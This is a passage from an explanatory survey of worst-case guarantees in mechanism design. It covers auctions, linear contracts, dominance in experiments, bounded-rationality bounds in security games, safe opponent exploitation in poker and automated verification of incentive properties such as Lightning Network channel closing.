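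A seller may not know the distribution of values either. Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, suppose that the seller knows only the average second-highest value, perhaps from prices in past auctions. An ordinary second-price auction earns that amount on average. No mechanism that lets bidders opt out at no loss can guarantee more, because under some distribution with the same average second-highest value, even a seller who knew the distribution could not earn more. Under that distribution, a given bidder would accept a price of x with probability a/x for some constant a. Every price in the relevant range therefore earns the same average revenue from that bidder, so knowing the distribution doesn't help.

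If the seller knows only the average highest value, a second-price auction with a random minimum price gives the best revenue guarantee. A fixed minimum of $50 would earn nothing if every bidder's value were $49, but a random minimum would sometimes fall below $49 and allow a sale. This guarantee holds even when the bidders' values are correlated in unknown ways.

### Paying a share of the output

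Employers face a harder version of the problem, because they may not even know what their workers can do. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal, such as an employer, who hires an agent to produce something. The principal sees the output but not the agent's actions, and knows one action the agent could take, though the agent may have any number of others.

Suppose the known action produces output worth $100 on average and costs the agent $25 in effort. The principal offers a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share α of the output.

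1. By taking the known action, the agent can get 100α − 25 on average. If the agent takes a different action, it must be at least as good for them.
2. Effort never costs less than zero, so the agent's average pay is also at least 100α − 25.
3. For each dollar the agent receives, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α dollars. The principal therefore gets at least

G(α) = ((1 − α)/α) × (100α − 25) = 125 − 100α − 25/α.

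The derivative, −100 + 25/α², is zero at α = 1/2, where the guarantee is $25. In general, if the known action produces y at a cost c less than y, the best share is √(c/y) and the guarantee is (√y − √c)².

| Agent's share | Agent's assured payoff | Principal's guarantee | Principal's payoff if the agent takes the known action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $5 | $11.67 | $70 |
| 40% | $15 | $22.50 | $60 |
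| 50% | $25 | $25.00 | $50 |
| 60% | $35 | $23.33 | $40 |
| 75% | $50 | $16.67 | $25 |

With a half share, the principal can't be guaranteed more than $25, because the agent may have an effortless action that produces slightly more than $50 on average. The agent would prefer that action, since half of its output is slightly more than the $25 left after subtracting $25 for effort from half of $100. The principal would then get about $25.

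A bonus does worse in this example. Suppose the known action always produces exactly $100, and the principal pays $50 for any output of at least $80 and nothing otherwise. The agent again gets $25 from the known action. But the agent would get slightly more than $25 on average from an effortless action that produces $80 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. If the agent takes that action, the principal is left with about $15 on average.

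Carroll proves that no fixed contract gives the principal a better guarantee than the best linear one. The principal knows for certain only a minimum for the agent's payoff, so the contract has to link the two payoffs to guarantee the principal a minimum as well. For any contract, Carroll finds the linear relation between the two payoffs that produces its guarantee. A contract that follows this relation exactly never pays the agent less than the original did, so neither the agent's minimum nor the principal's falls.

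The principal can do slightly better by choosing the contract at random. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that randomizing over linear contracts guarantees more than the best single linear contract whenever that contract pays the agent a positive share. In the example, a coin flip between shares of 50 and 60 percent guarantees an average of $26.25, provided the agent's options do not depend on the result of the flip. Randomizing helps because the hidden action that does the most damage under one share does less under the other.

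The admissible behavior set is very wide, but the agent must not knowingly choose something worse for themselves than the known action, and hidden actions must not bring the agent large private benefits. If the agent could gain up to $24 on the side, for example by taking materials home, the best share would rise to 70 percent and the guarantee would fall to $9. If the agent could gain $75 or more, no contract would guarantee the principal anything. Carroll says the model does not suit cases where the agent might steal all the output.

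The result also assumes that the principal cannot make the agent pay. Otherwise, the principal could sell the agent the whole output in advance for $75 and keep that amount whatever the agent did.

### Whether people find the dominant strategy

These guarantees are useful only if people recognize their best choice. Laboratory experiments show that they often don't, even in a second-price auction. Kagel, Harstad and Levin found in 1987 that people were much more likely to follow the dominant strategy when the price rose in the open than when they submitted sealed bids. Kagel and Levin reported similar behavior in second-price auctions in 1993. A typical mistake is to bid somewhat more than the item is worth. Bidding above value improves the chance of winning, but bidders can easily overlook that every additional win is at a price above their value.

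Li explains the difference between the two formats with a stricter standard. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at the first point where a person could depart from it, its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. Honest bidding in a sealed-bid auction doesn't meet this standard. Ana might bid $11 and win the bicycle for $6, or bid her true value of $10 and lose to a higher bid, so the best result of overbidding is better than the worst result of honesty. She has to compare the bids case by case to see that overbidding never helps.

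In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. Suppose Ana values the item at $10. While the price is below $10, quitting gets her nothing, and staying in with a plan to quit at $10 can't do worse. Once the price is above $10, the best she can do by staying in is lose the auction and break even, which quitting guarantees. The right choice is always obvious without any reasoning about the other bidders.

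Li tested this in 2015 on 144 people at Ohio State University, in groups of four. Their values for a money prize ranged from $10 to $130. In each auction, Li measured how far the second-highest bid was from the second-highest value. This difference would be zero if everyone followed the dominant strategy.

| | Sealed bids | Ascending price |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
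| Average error, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |

For comparison, the winner would have made about $4 on average if everyone had bid correctly. The gap between the formats also appeared in an unfamiliar variant of both auctions, so experience with ordinary auctions probably doesn't explain it.

The same people also divided up four prizes worth at most $1.25 each, in a random order of priority. In one version they all submitted ranked lists in advance, and in the other they took turns picking. Listing the prizes from most to least valuable is a dominant strategy, but 29 percent of the lists contained an error. The wrong allocation resulted in 36 percent of the games with lists and 7 percent of the games with turns. Li repeated the test in 2017 with 404 people, a single round and prizes of up to $15. The failure rates were 40 percent with lists and 8 percent with turns, so higher stakes did not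 solve the problem.

Each incorrect list violates the bound that a safety proof would assume. A bound that fails for more than a quarter of the lists is clearly unsound, and even when people take turns, the failure rate is far above one in ten thousand. But these results come from students playing for small sums, and people who make the same decision many times for a living may do better.

The reason for the improvement is also in dispute. A later replication added formats between the sealed-bid and ascending auctions. It found no significant benefit from bidding as the price rises, the feature that makes dominance obvious in Li's theory. Almost all of the improvement came from differences in the feedback people received.

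The stricter standard also rules out useful mechanisms. In top trading cycles, people who each own one item swap in rings, so that everyone in a ring gets their favorite among the items still available. Honesty is a dominant strategy, but Li proves that no version for three or more people makes it obviously dominant.

Dominance may also conflict with clarity. Nagel and Saitto (2025) argue in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* that a designer who wants dominant strategies often has to hide participants' earlier moves from each other, since people who see a move can react to it. But experiments and theory suggest that more transparent rules can make behavior more predictable. Nagel and Saitto therefore propose requiring only that a strategy be dominant when the others do not react to what they see.

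### Guarantees that need less from participants

Another response is to assume only the regularities that experiments support. Velez and Brown (2026), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, assume that people choose an option more often the better it is for them on average. People can still make mistakes, but worse mistakes must be rarer. Velez and Brown then study behavior of this kind that is close to an equilibrium, meaning that nobody could gain much by changing their choice.

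In the bicycle auction, a bidder may still bid dishonestly if all three bidders know each other's values. Ben expects to lose to Ana, so he can bid $6 instead of $8 without being worse off, and the price falls from $8 to $6. If Ben thinks Ana's value might be only $7, the same bid is risky, because he could lose a bicycle that he would have won for $7. Uncertainty about the others makes honesty more attractive. Velez and Brown say this fits a common view among experimental economists that dominant-strategy mechanisms work better when people have less information about each other.

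Their main result is that a mechanism in which people just report their preferences works for every shared belief about the likely values if and only if it meets two conditions. Honesty must be a dominant strategy, and nobody must be able to change the outcome with a lie that leaves them no worse off. The second-price auction fails the second condition because of bids like Ben's. Top trading cycles meets both, though it can't meet Li's standard.

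The positive half of this result requires little honesty. If people have ten possible reports, they only have to choose the honest one at least a tenth of the time. This makes any lie that could backfire against honest people worse on average than telling the truth, and people rarely tell such lies near an equilibrium. However, the theory applies only once behavior has settled close to an equilibrium. Velez and Brown consider it suited to experienced participants, which Li's subjects were not in their first few rounds.

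People may also be unsure of their own values. Suppose Ana thinks the bicycle is worth between $9 and $11 to her but cannot be more precise. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014), in *Knightian Robustness of Single-Parameter Domains*, prove that she will then bid between $9 and $11, as long as she never makes a bid when another would never do worse and would sometimes do better. The theorem covers many mechanisms in which a single number describes each person's value and reporting it honestly is a dominant strategy for anyone who knows it.

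It also limits the damage from such uncertainty. Suppose ten neighbors use a standard mechanism of this type to decide whether to build a shared playground, and each is unsure of its value to them within a range of $50. Their decision will leave the group at most 2 × 10 × 50 = $1,000 worse off than the best decision would. This bound does not cover the mistakes in Li's experiment, where people knew their values exactly and still chose dominated bids. Bounding the damage from those mistakes requires an assumption about how large people's errors can be.

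### Objections to planning for the worst case

Most of these results rank rules by their worst outcome, a criterion called maximin. Critics find maximin hard to justify because it ignores how likely the worst case is. In Carroll's example, it recommends giving the worker a half share even if the employer is almost sure that the worker has no hidden options. Such an employer would expect to earn only $50 that way, but about $70 by giving the worker 30 percent.

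The maximin criterion also ignores any advantage outside the worst case. *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2019), a comment on Chung and Ely's paper, disputes their conclusion and discusses side bets. Suppose two bidders disagree about a third bidder's value, and the seller offers to arrange a bet between them for a fee. Nobody has to accept, so the offer need not reduce the seller's minimum revenue, and it sometimes increases the seller's total revenue. Maximin ranks the auctions with and without the offer equally.

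Another complaint is that the worst case is absurd, since workers rarely have secret ways to produce $50 of output without effort. Carroll replies that a linear contract is still optimal when the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of average output. The result also holds if the agent has at most one action that the principal does not know about, provided it could be any action.

The principal in Carroll's model also has no probabilities for which actions exist, but knows the exact probabilities of each action's results. Carroll suggests that the results may depend on familiar physical events, while a complete list of someone's options is too abstract to assign probabilities to. Decision theorists have derived maximin from axioms about rational choice, but Carroll concedes that the axioms alone would not explain which uncertainties should be given probabilities and which should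 be handled by maximin.

Researchers in the Soviet Union arrived at the criterion separately. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces it to Yu. B. Germeier, who published a theorem on the "maximum guaranteed result" in 1971. V. N. Burkov's school of control theory likewise represented a manager's uncertainty about subordinates as a set of possibilities, without assigning them probabilities.

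People can use a guarantee without accepting maximin, which is the reply most relevant to safety. Carroll suggests that real decision makers may be content with a rule that performs reasonably well across a range of models, an approach that the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. An employer who needs at least $10 to stay in business could choose the 30 percent share, which guarantees $11.67 and pays $70 if the worker takes the known action. A safety specification similarly limits harm and leaves the designer free to choose the most useful policy within that limit. The objection to maximin therefore applies to choosing the rule with the highest minimum, and much less to requiring a minimum.

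## Allowing for people who reason imperfectly

A proof that assumes people choose perfectly does not cover mistakes like those in Li's experiments. Dropping all assumptions about people's choices would cover these mistakes, but the proof would then make no use of what the designer knows about their goals.

A bounded-rationality envelope lies between the worst-case and game-theoretic bounds. It defines the set of admissible behaviors by how far people may fall short of their own best choice. The designer needs to know roughly what people want, and then has to decide how large a shortfall to allow.

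### One guard and two targets

Much of the work on these envelopes concerns security games, in which a defender spreads guards over several targets and an attacker then picks one. These are Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. The defender may commit to probabilities, such as guarding a door on 60 percent of days. The attacker may learn these probabilities but not where the guards will be on a given day.

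In an invented example, one guard covers target 1 with probability p and target 2 the rest of the time. An attacker who finds no guard gains 10 at target 1 or 4 at target 2, and the defender loses 5 or 10. If the guard is there, neither side gains or loses anything. The averages are:

| | Attacker's gain | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on target 1 | 10(1 − p) | 5(1 − p) |
| Attack on target 2 | 4p | 10p |

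An attacker who reasons perfectly is willing to choose target 1 as long as 10(1 − p) is at least 4p, so p can be at most 10/14, or about 0.71. At that value, the attacker is indifferent between the targets. The defender loses 1.43 on average if the attacker chooses target 1, but even the slightest mistake can lead the attacker to choose target 2, where the average loss is 7.14.

The simplest envelope contains every choice that is at most ε worse for the attacker than the best one. If ε is 2, the defender can rule out an attack on target 2 only by making it more than 2 worse for the attacker than an attack on target 1. This requires p to be just under 8/14, or about 0.57, and the loss rises to 2.14. A defender who assumes nothing about the attacker sets p = 1/3 and loses 3.33 whichever target is attacked.

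| Largest error allowed (ε) | p | Loss if the attacker stays within the bound | Loss if the attacker chooses target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.43 | 7.14 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.79 | 6.43 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 2.14 | 5.71 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 2.86 | 4.29 |
| 5.33 or more | 0.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Once ε reaches 5.33, the envelope adds nothing to a worst-case analysis without it.

### What small errors cost

Because p must stay just under 8/14, the defender has no best choice. At exactly 8/14, target 2 is exactly 2 worse and so still inside the envelope, while any smaller p could be raised slightly. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* by counting only errors strictly smaller than ε, and they prove that a best strategy then always exists.

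They also show that small errors usually reduce the leader's payoff only slightly. The guard example can illustrate the proof, which mixes two strategies. If the guard never covers target 1, attacking it is better by 10. If the defender leaves target 1 uncovered a fifth of the time and uses the original p of 0.71 otherwise, p falls to 0.57 and the advantage of attacking target 1 becomes a fifth of 10, which is the required 2.

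In general, let Δ be the margin by which the leader can make any given action the follower's best. If ε is smaller than Δ, allowing for the errors lowers the leader's payoff by at most ε/Δ of the full range of the leader's payoffs. In the guard example Δ is only 4, because an unguarded target 2 beats a fully guarded target 1 by 4. When ε is 2, the theorem's bound on the extra loss is therefore 5, although the actual extra loss is 0.71.

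Gan and colleagues also give a game in which the strategies designed against a perfect attacker and against an arbitrary one both do worse than the best robust strategy by at least a quarter of the payoff range. But the robust strategy can be hard to find. The running time of their exact method grows exponentially with the number of the follower's actions, and they prove that finding even a close approximation is NP-hard, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist.

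With several followers, the leader can't be sure how they will act even if nobody makes mistakes, because they may settle into any of several equilibria. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) therefore has the leader plan for the worst equilibrium. A single follower who is indifferent between actions might choose the one the leader prefers, but a group has less reason to accommodate the leader, since the equilibrium that suits the leader may be worse for all of them.

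### Mistakes that are rarer when they cost more

An ε envelope treats all mistakes smaller than ε alike and excludes larger ones. People's behavior seems to change more gradually. Quantal response models assume that people choose an option more often the better it is for them. The usual version is the formula with β that Fisac and colleagues used to forecast where people walk. With β = 1 and p = 0.57, the attacker chooses target 2 about 12 percent of the time. With p = 0.71, the targets are equally attractive, so the attacker chooses target 2 half the time whatever β is. The average loss is then 4.29 instead of 1.43.

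A quantal response model with a fixed β predicts how an attacker will behave, but the defender may have the wrong β. *Monotonic Maximin* (Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) turns the model into a bound by keeping only the assumption that a better option for the attacker is at least as likely as a worse one. Its admissible behavior set contains every pattern of attack that satisfies this assumption, so it needs no parameter. Velez and Brown make a similar assumption about bidders.

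The most harmful pattern is provably always one in which the attacker picks with equal probability among their best few options. With two targets, the defender only has to consider an attacker who always picks the better target and one who picks at random. At p = 0.57, this limits the average loss to 3.93, compared with 5.71 if the attacker may do anything. But the best guarantee is still 3.33, at p = 1/3, so assuming monotone response doesn't improve it in this example.

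It helps more in Jiang and colleagues' three-target example. Against the worst monotone attacker, their strategy guarantees the defender an average payoff of −3.65, compared with −4.38 for the strategy designed for an arbitrary attacker and −3.80 for the one designed for a perfect attacker.

This guarantee holds only on average. Under the same strategy, an attack on target 3 gives the defender an average payoff of about −8.8. The guarantee is higher because a monotone attacker must choose target 2, which is equally attractive and much better defended, as often as target 3. If the attacker found target 3 even slightly more attractive than target 2, they could attack it every time without leaving the set. The defender can prevent this with almost no loss by making target 2 slightly more attractive. Detecting that an attacker has left the set is harder, because any single attack is consistent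 with staying in it.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated games, not on people. With six targets, three guards and unrelated payoffs for the two sides, it earned the defender 0.37 on average against the worst monotone attacker. The strategy designed for a perfect attacker earned 0.03, and the best quantal response strategy they tried earned 0.10. Their method had to score highest because it is by definition the best reply to that attacker, so only the size of the difference is informative.

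They also describe MATCH, which limits the defender's extra loss from an attacker's mistake in proportion to what the attacker loses by making it. Suppose the defender may lose at most one extra unit for each unit the attacker gives up. In the guard example, p is then about 0.52. The defender loses 2.41 if the attacker chooses well and 5.17 if the attacker chooses target 2, which leaves the attacker 2.76 worse off. This bound has no sudden cutoff, but it permits the most harm from the least rational people.

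### Limited reasoning and learning

Level-k models limit how many steps ahead people think, and suit situations where neither side sees the other's choice first. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, and so on. An envelope can cover a stated range of levels.

A level-1 attacker expects the guard to be at either target with equal probability, and so attacks target 1. A level-1 guard expects a random attack and covers target 2, where the loss would be larger. A level-2 attacker expects the guard to be at target 2 and also attacks target 1. If the envelope contains only levels 1 and 2, the guard can stay at target 1 and lose nothing. But a level-3 attacker expects the guard to be at target 1 and attacks target 2, and the defender loses 10. The envelope is therefore dangerous unless the designer has good evidence about the highest level that occurs.

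When people make the same choice repeatedly, a designer can instead assume a limit on their regret, which is the difference between what the best single option would have earned over the whole period and what their choices earned. Suppose the guard keeps p at 0.5, so that target 1 is worth 3 more to the attacker than target 2. An attacker whose average regret is at most 0.3 can choose target 2 in at most a tenth of attacks, and the defender's average loss is at most 2.75. The regret limit allows for any method of learning and can also describe a population. However, the attacker may make all their mistakes early, so the bound is of little use for predicting any particular attack.

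### Students, pirates and eight doors

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, developed a program called COBRA and tested it on human players. It plans for an ε envelope, meaning every choice within ε of the attacker's best. It can also allow for anchoring, the tendency of people with little information to assume that all possibilities are equally likely. A parameter α sets the weight of that assumption, and the rest goes to what the person has observed.

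Assuming that the attacker anchors can make the defender's position look much better than it is. Suppose α is 0.5 in the guard example. An attacker who makes no other mistakes will then attack target 1 until p reaches 0.93, where the defender loses only 0.36. If the attacker instead sees the probabilities correctly, they attack target 2 and the defender loses 9.29.

The experiment represented the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport as eight doors guarded by three pirates. A student tried to steal treasure from behind one of the doors. Each door had its own rewards and penalties for both sides. Before choosing, students saw the guards' positions in 0, 5 or 20 earlier rounds, or the exact probability of a guard at each door. Students started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point. 218 people played 2,960 games, with 40 people in each condition.

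Pita and colleagues used four sets of payoffs. In the first three, the defender could lose heavily if the attacker made a small mistake. The fourth was zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker's mistakes can then only help the defender, so planning for them doesn't change the defender's best strategy, as Pita and colleagues proved.

With the first payoffs and exact probabilities, the strategy for a perfect attacker earned the pirates an average of −2.19 points, while COBRA with α = 0.37 earned −0.33. With the third payoffs, however, the strategy for a perfect attacker did significantly better than all the others in the original comparison. Pita and colleagues then recruited 40 more students and found that COBRA with α = 0.5 beat it, scoring −1.35 against −1.5. This result is weak evidence because they looked for a better α after seeing the first result.

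The average reward does not show whether the envelope was sound. For that, one needs to know how often students chose a door that gave the pirates at least the reward their strategy was supposed to guarantee. The results for students who knew the exact probabilities were:

| Assumption about the student | Pirates' assured reward, payoffs 1 | Assurance held, payoffs 1 | Payoffs 2 | Payoffs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
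| Perfect choice | 0.39 | 12.5% | 10% | 25% |
| Errors up to 2.5 | −0.36 | 70% | 55% | 60% |
| Errors up to 2.5, with constant anchoring | −0.30 | 95% | 47.5% | 25% |
| Any choice | −1.63 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every choice within 2.5 points of the student's best would have met the assurance in the second row, so at least 30 to 45 percent of choices exceeded the bound. Allowing for errors was much more realistic than assuming perfection, but a safety proof could not rely on a bound that fails this often.

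The optimization makes errors beyond the program's allowance more harmful. The published payoffs and probabilities imply that five of the eight doors in the first game were almost exactly 2.5 points worse for the student than the best one. The program had moved guards away from those doors until they were just unattractive enough to ignore. The pirates would lose about 4.6 points on average if the student chose one of these doors and 3.7 if the student chose another, so a student who erred slightly more than the program allowed could do serious damage. A designer can reduce this risk by leaving a margin between the harmful options and the limit of the allowed errors, which amounts to choosing a larger ε.

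### Airports and experts

Los Angeles International Airport has used game theory to schedule security staff since August 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has done so since October 2009. The airport's program assumed a perfectly rational attacker, and Pita and colleagues suggested their results could improve it. An and Tambe list other projects, including a Transportation Security Administration test inside an airport and an evaluation of patrols against fare evasion and crime on the Los Angeles Metro.

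These projects show that agencies can use randomized schedules. They provide much less evidence about the size of attackers' mistakes, because serious attacks are rare. Jiang and colleagues note that data on terrorist attacks are hard to get, and that a model fitted in the laboratory may not suit a different population and setting.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) tested that concern in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* by recruiting both security intelligence experts and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The experts were more rational than the online workers, but a fitted quantal response model still gave the defender better results than assuming perfect rationality. The fitted model also beat MATCH, which had outperformed an earlier behavioral model, though to a more limited extent with the experts. It needed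 enough data to do better than MATCH in a new, larger game. These results favor fitted models for earning a good average reward, but such a model gives no guarantee when it is wrong.

### Exploiting mistakes safely in poker

Poker researchers use a different approach, which limits the losses from a wrong model of the opponent. Two-player poker is zero-sum, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. A player can win more by exploiting an opponent's habits, but risks losing if those habits change. The exploitability of a strategy is how far its worst average result falls below the value of the game.

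Rock-paper-scissors has a value of zero. Suppose a player believes that the opponent chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If the belief is right, always playing paper would win 0.25 points per round on average, but it would lose one point per round to someone who always plays scissors.

A player who wants to risk at most 0.1 can play paper in a tenth of rounds and choose at random otherwise, which wins 0.025. Playing rock a third of the time and moving a tenth of all rounds from scissors to paper wins 0.05 with the same worst case. The best way to exploit a model within a fixed risk is therefore not just to blend the safest strategy with the most aggressive one.

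Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a way to compute poker strategies that exploit a model of an opponent while limiting the losses if the model is wrong. They imagine an opponent who follows the model with probability q and otherwise does whatever is most damaging. They call the best reply to this opponent a restricted Nash response. It is an equilibrium strategy if q is 0 and the best response to the model if q is 1. They prove that each restricted Nash response does as well against the model as any strategy that is no more exploitable.

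They tested this with computer players in Texas Hold'em, limiting exploitability to about 100 millibets per hand (a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet). One of the opponents, A60, was a weak program. These are the results of three strategies in millibets per hand:

| Strategy | Against A60 | Worst result against eight programs | Average against the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a model of A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
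| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 0 | 56 |

Against one program it did not fit, the best response lost nearly as much as a player who folds every hand, who loses 750. The restricted response gave up almost three quarters of the winnings against A60 to keep its losses elsewhere small.

Later work extends the guarantee to new situations. In large games nobody has an exact equilibrium, so *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) measures safety from the worst case of the player's approximate strategy. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses an opponent's observed habits to propose a counter-strategy, then calculates its exact worst case in the original game before the player uses it. The method works only for games small enough to solve. Players also need to learn about their opponents,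 who often fold without revealing their cards. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) requires every move made to learn about them to respect a worst-case floor too.

The guard could use the same idea. Suppose the defender can accept a loss of at most 4. Setting p to 0.4 guarantees this against any attacker, and the loss is only 3 if the attacker errs by less than 4.4. Compared with assuming nothing, the defender risks losing 0.67 more for a chance to save 0.33. The safety claim then depends only on the guaranteed maximum loss, and a wrong ε affects only how well the system performs. But poker players can make up for one bad hand with many good ones, while later successes can't undo an injury caused by a machine, so a safety proof needs to limit harm in each encounter.

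### Measuring ε

Pita and colleagues chose ε = 2.5 by hand, partly because it produced strategies clearly different from the alternatives, and left a better method to future work. An engineer could instead record many choices, measure how far each fell short of the best available, and set ε near the top of the recorded range. The ranking argument behind conformal prediction would then limit how often the next choice falls short by more than ε, provided it arises in the same way as the recorded ones.

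Measuring ε requires knowing what people want. In the second pirate game, COBRA left one door permanently unguarded, which gave the student a certain 3 points. Another door had the highest average payoff, 3.64 points, but more than half the time the student lost 2 points there. Someone who took the certain 3 points would appear to have made an error of 0.64, although they may have disliked risk. If the engineer is wrong about the person's goals, the measured ε includes the engineer's mistake as well.

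A value of ε measured at one level of stakes may also be wrong at another, because ε is in the same units as the payoffs. In the guard example, an attacker who misjudges p by 0.14 can make an error of up to 2. If all the payoffs become ten times larger, the same misjudgment can cause an error of up to 20, and an envelope with ε = 2 covers only misjudgments of up to 0.014. But if people err because they ignore differences of less than 2 points, ε should stay at 2. An engineer therefore has to know why people make mistakes before applying a measured value at different stakes. Higher stakes may also make people more careful, although larger prizes did not help Li's subjects.

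A value that holds in one situation can fail in another, even with the same people and the same stakes. In the pirate games, the constant anchoring assumption held for 95 percent of choices with one set of payoffs but only 25 percent with another.

The ε that gives the best average performance is also likely to be too small for a proof. If attackers in the guard example follow the quantal response formula with β = 1, the defender's average loss is lowest when ε is about 2.3, and attackers exceed that bound about 9 percent of the time. Raising ε to 5.33 lowers that rate to about one in 200, but the envelope no longer helps at that point, so no useful ε can lower the rate to one in 10,000.

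The result is better if people are more consistent. With β = 3, an ε of about 3.1 is enough to keep exceedances to one in 10,000, and the defender's loss within the bound is 2.5 instead of 3.33. Whether the envelope is both reliable and useful therefore depends on how quickly mistakes become rarer as they get larger, and a designer would need a great deal of data to measure this at such low rates.

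## Checking incentive claims by machine

The proofs about auctions, contracts and guards were short enough to write by hand. But a protocol with several participants and many moves can have trillions of combinations of plans, and a handwritten proof may miss a combination that lets somebody cheat. Software can check them all if someone first writes down every possible move and what each participant wants.

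### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

Ordinary model checking searches every possible run of a system for one that breaks a requirement. Rational verification, developed by Michael Wooldridge, Julian Gutierrez, Alessandro Abate and others, searches only the runs in which participants sensibly pursue their own goals. These are usually the runs that arise in a Nash equilibrium, where no participant can gain by changing only their own plan.

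*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes EVE, a tool for checking incentive claims. The user supplies a model of the system and writes each participant's goal and the claim to check in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about how events unfold, such as "the gate never opens while a train is near". EVE determines whether the claim holds in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium.

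In a safety proof, the claim must hold in every equilibrium. Suppose two drivers meet at a one-lane bridge and each can go or wait. If only one goes, that driver gains 2 and the other gains 1. If both wait, they gain nothing, and if both go, they crash and lose 10 each. In two equilibria, one driver goes and the other waits, so nobody crashes. In a third, each driver goes with probability 2/13, and they crash about 2.4 percent of the time. A tool that checked only plans without random choices would miss this third equilibrium.

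Even a claim about every equilibrium assumes that the drivers reach one, but if each expects the other to wait, both go. A dominant strategy would avoid this problem, but neither driver has one. A claim about every equilibrium is also trivially true when there are no equilibria, so it matters that EVE can check whether one exists.

*Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) studies a version of rational verification that suits machines with human users. The machine's program is fixed, and the verifier checks whether the machine achieves its objective under every rational response by the other players.

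These checks can take extremely long. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) reports that the main problems are 2EXPTIME-complete when goals are written in linear temporal logic, so the worst-case running time grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for an input of size n. This is about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. Several versions of the problem need only polynomial time or memory if the goals are restricted to a simpler fragment of the logic, which can still express many useful requirements about how a system responds to events.

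### Games that involve chance

PRISM-games, by Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman, David Parker and colleagues, handles systems in which moves have random results. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), the tool builds the whole game, checks a requirement against it and produces strategies for the players.

As with reachability grids, the number of states grows exponentially, here with the number of players. Two robots on an 8 by 8 grid have 4,096 joint positions, and four have about 17 million. Adding players also makes each state harder to process, because the program has to solve a small game between them there repeatedly. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) identifies the time spent solving these games as the main limitation of its method.

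When players have separate goals, PRISM-games computes particular equilibria, such as the one with the highest total payoff. In the bridge example, it returns an equilibrium without crashes and omits the one with a 2.4 percent crash risk. The result helps in designing robots that will follow the computed strategies, but it does not bound what people will do.

### A payment channel as a game tree

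*CheckMate* (Brugger, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that proves incentive claims about protocols for all payoffs satisfying stated conditions. The paper tests the tool on the Lightning Network, which lets people exchange Bitcoin without recording each payment on the main blockchain. Two people, say Dina and Erik, put money into a shared channel and privately update how much belongs to each. To close the channel, one of them publishes the current split. Dina could cheat by publishing an old split that gave her more.

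In a simplified version, Dina moves first and Erik may respond:

| Dina's move | Erik's reply | Dina's payoff | Erik's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes honestly on her own | None | α − ε | α |
| Proposes closing together | Signs | α | α |
| Proposes closing together | Ignores it | −a | −b |
| Publishes an old split | Ignores it | d + α − ε | −d + α |
| Publishes an old split | Proves the fraud | −a | a − f + α |

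Here a and b are the two balances, d is the amount Dina tries to steal and f is the transaction fee. The model treats the benefit of closing, α, and the cost of waiting, ε, as infinitesimal, meaning smaller than any sum of money.

CheckMate represents each move as a true-or-false variable and requires exactly one move to be true at each turn. It fixes the moves that make up honest behavior and adds a formula for the property it has to prove. A solver for logic and arithmetic then looks for a strategy that satisfies all these constraints. The right reply may depend on the amounts. For example, Erik does better by proving the fraud than by ignoring it only if a + d exceeds f. CheckMate splits such problems into cases and looks for a strategy in each.

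A protocol has to pass three tests:

- Weak immunity means that people who follow the protocol never lose, whatever the others do.
- Collusion resilience means that no group can increase its total payoff by deviating.
- Practicality means that each honest move is best for the person making it, if everyone acts selfishly from then on.

Weak immunity is a worst-case guarantee over all moves in the model, so it holds even if people are irrational. The other two properties depend on incentives.

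Weak immunity requires each balance to be at least as large as the fee. If Dina has $2 in the channel and the fee is $5, Erik loses $3 if he proves the fraud and loses d if he ignores it. When Brugger and colleagues removed this condition from the full closing model, CheckMate recovered it by computing the weakest precondition, the least restrictive assumption that makes the property true.

If the property fails, the tool can return the moves that break it. In the simplified game, the honest behavior of closing together fails weak immunity because Erik can ignore Dina's proposal and leave her money locked. The same behavior passes all three tests in the full model, which includes more moves. That model has 221 nodes and about 16 trillion combinations of strategies, and the run takes about 18 seconds.

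### An attack by two intermediaries

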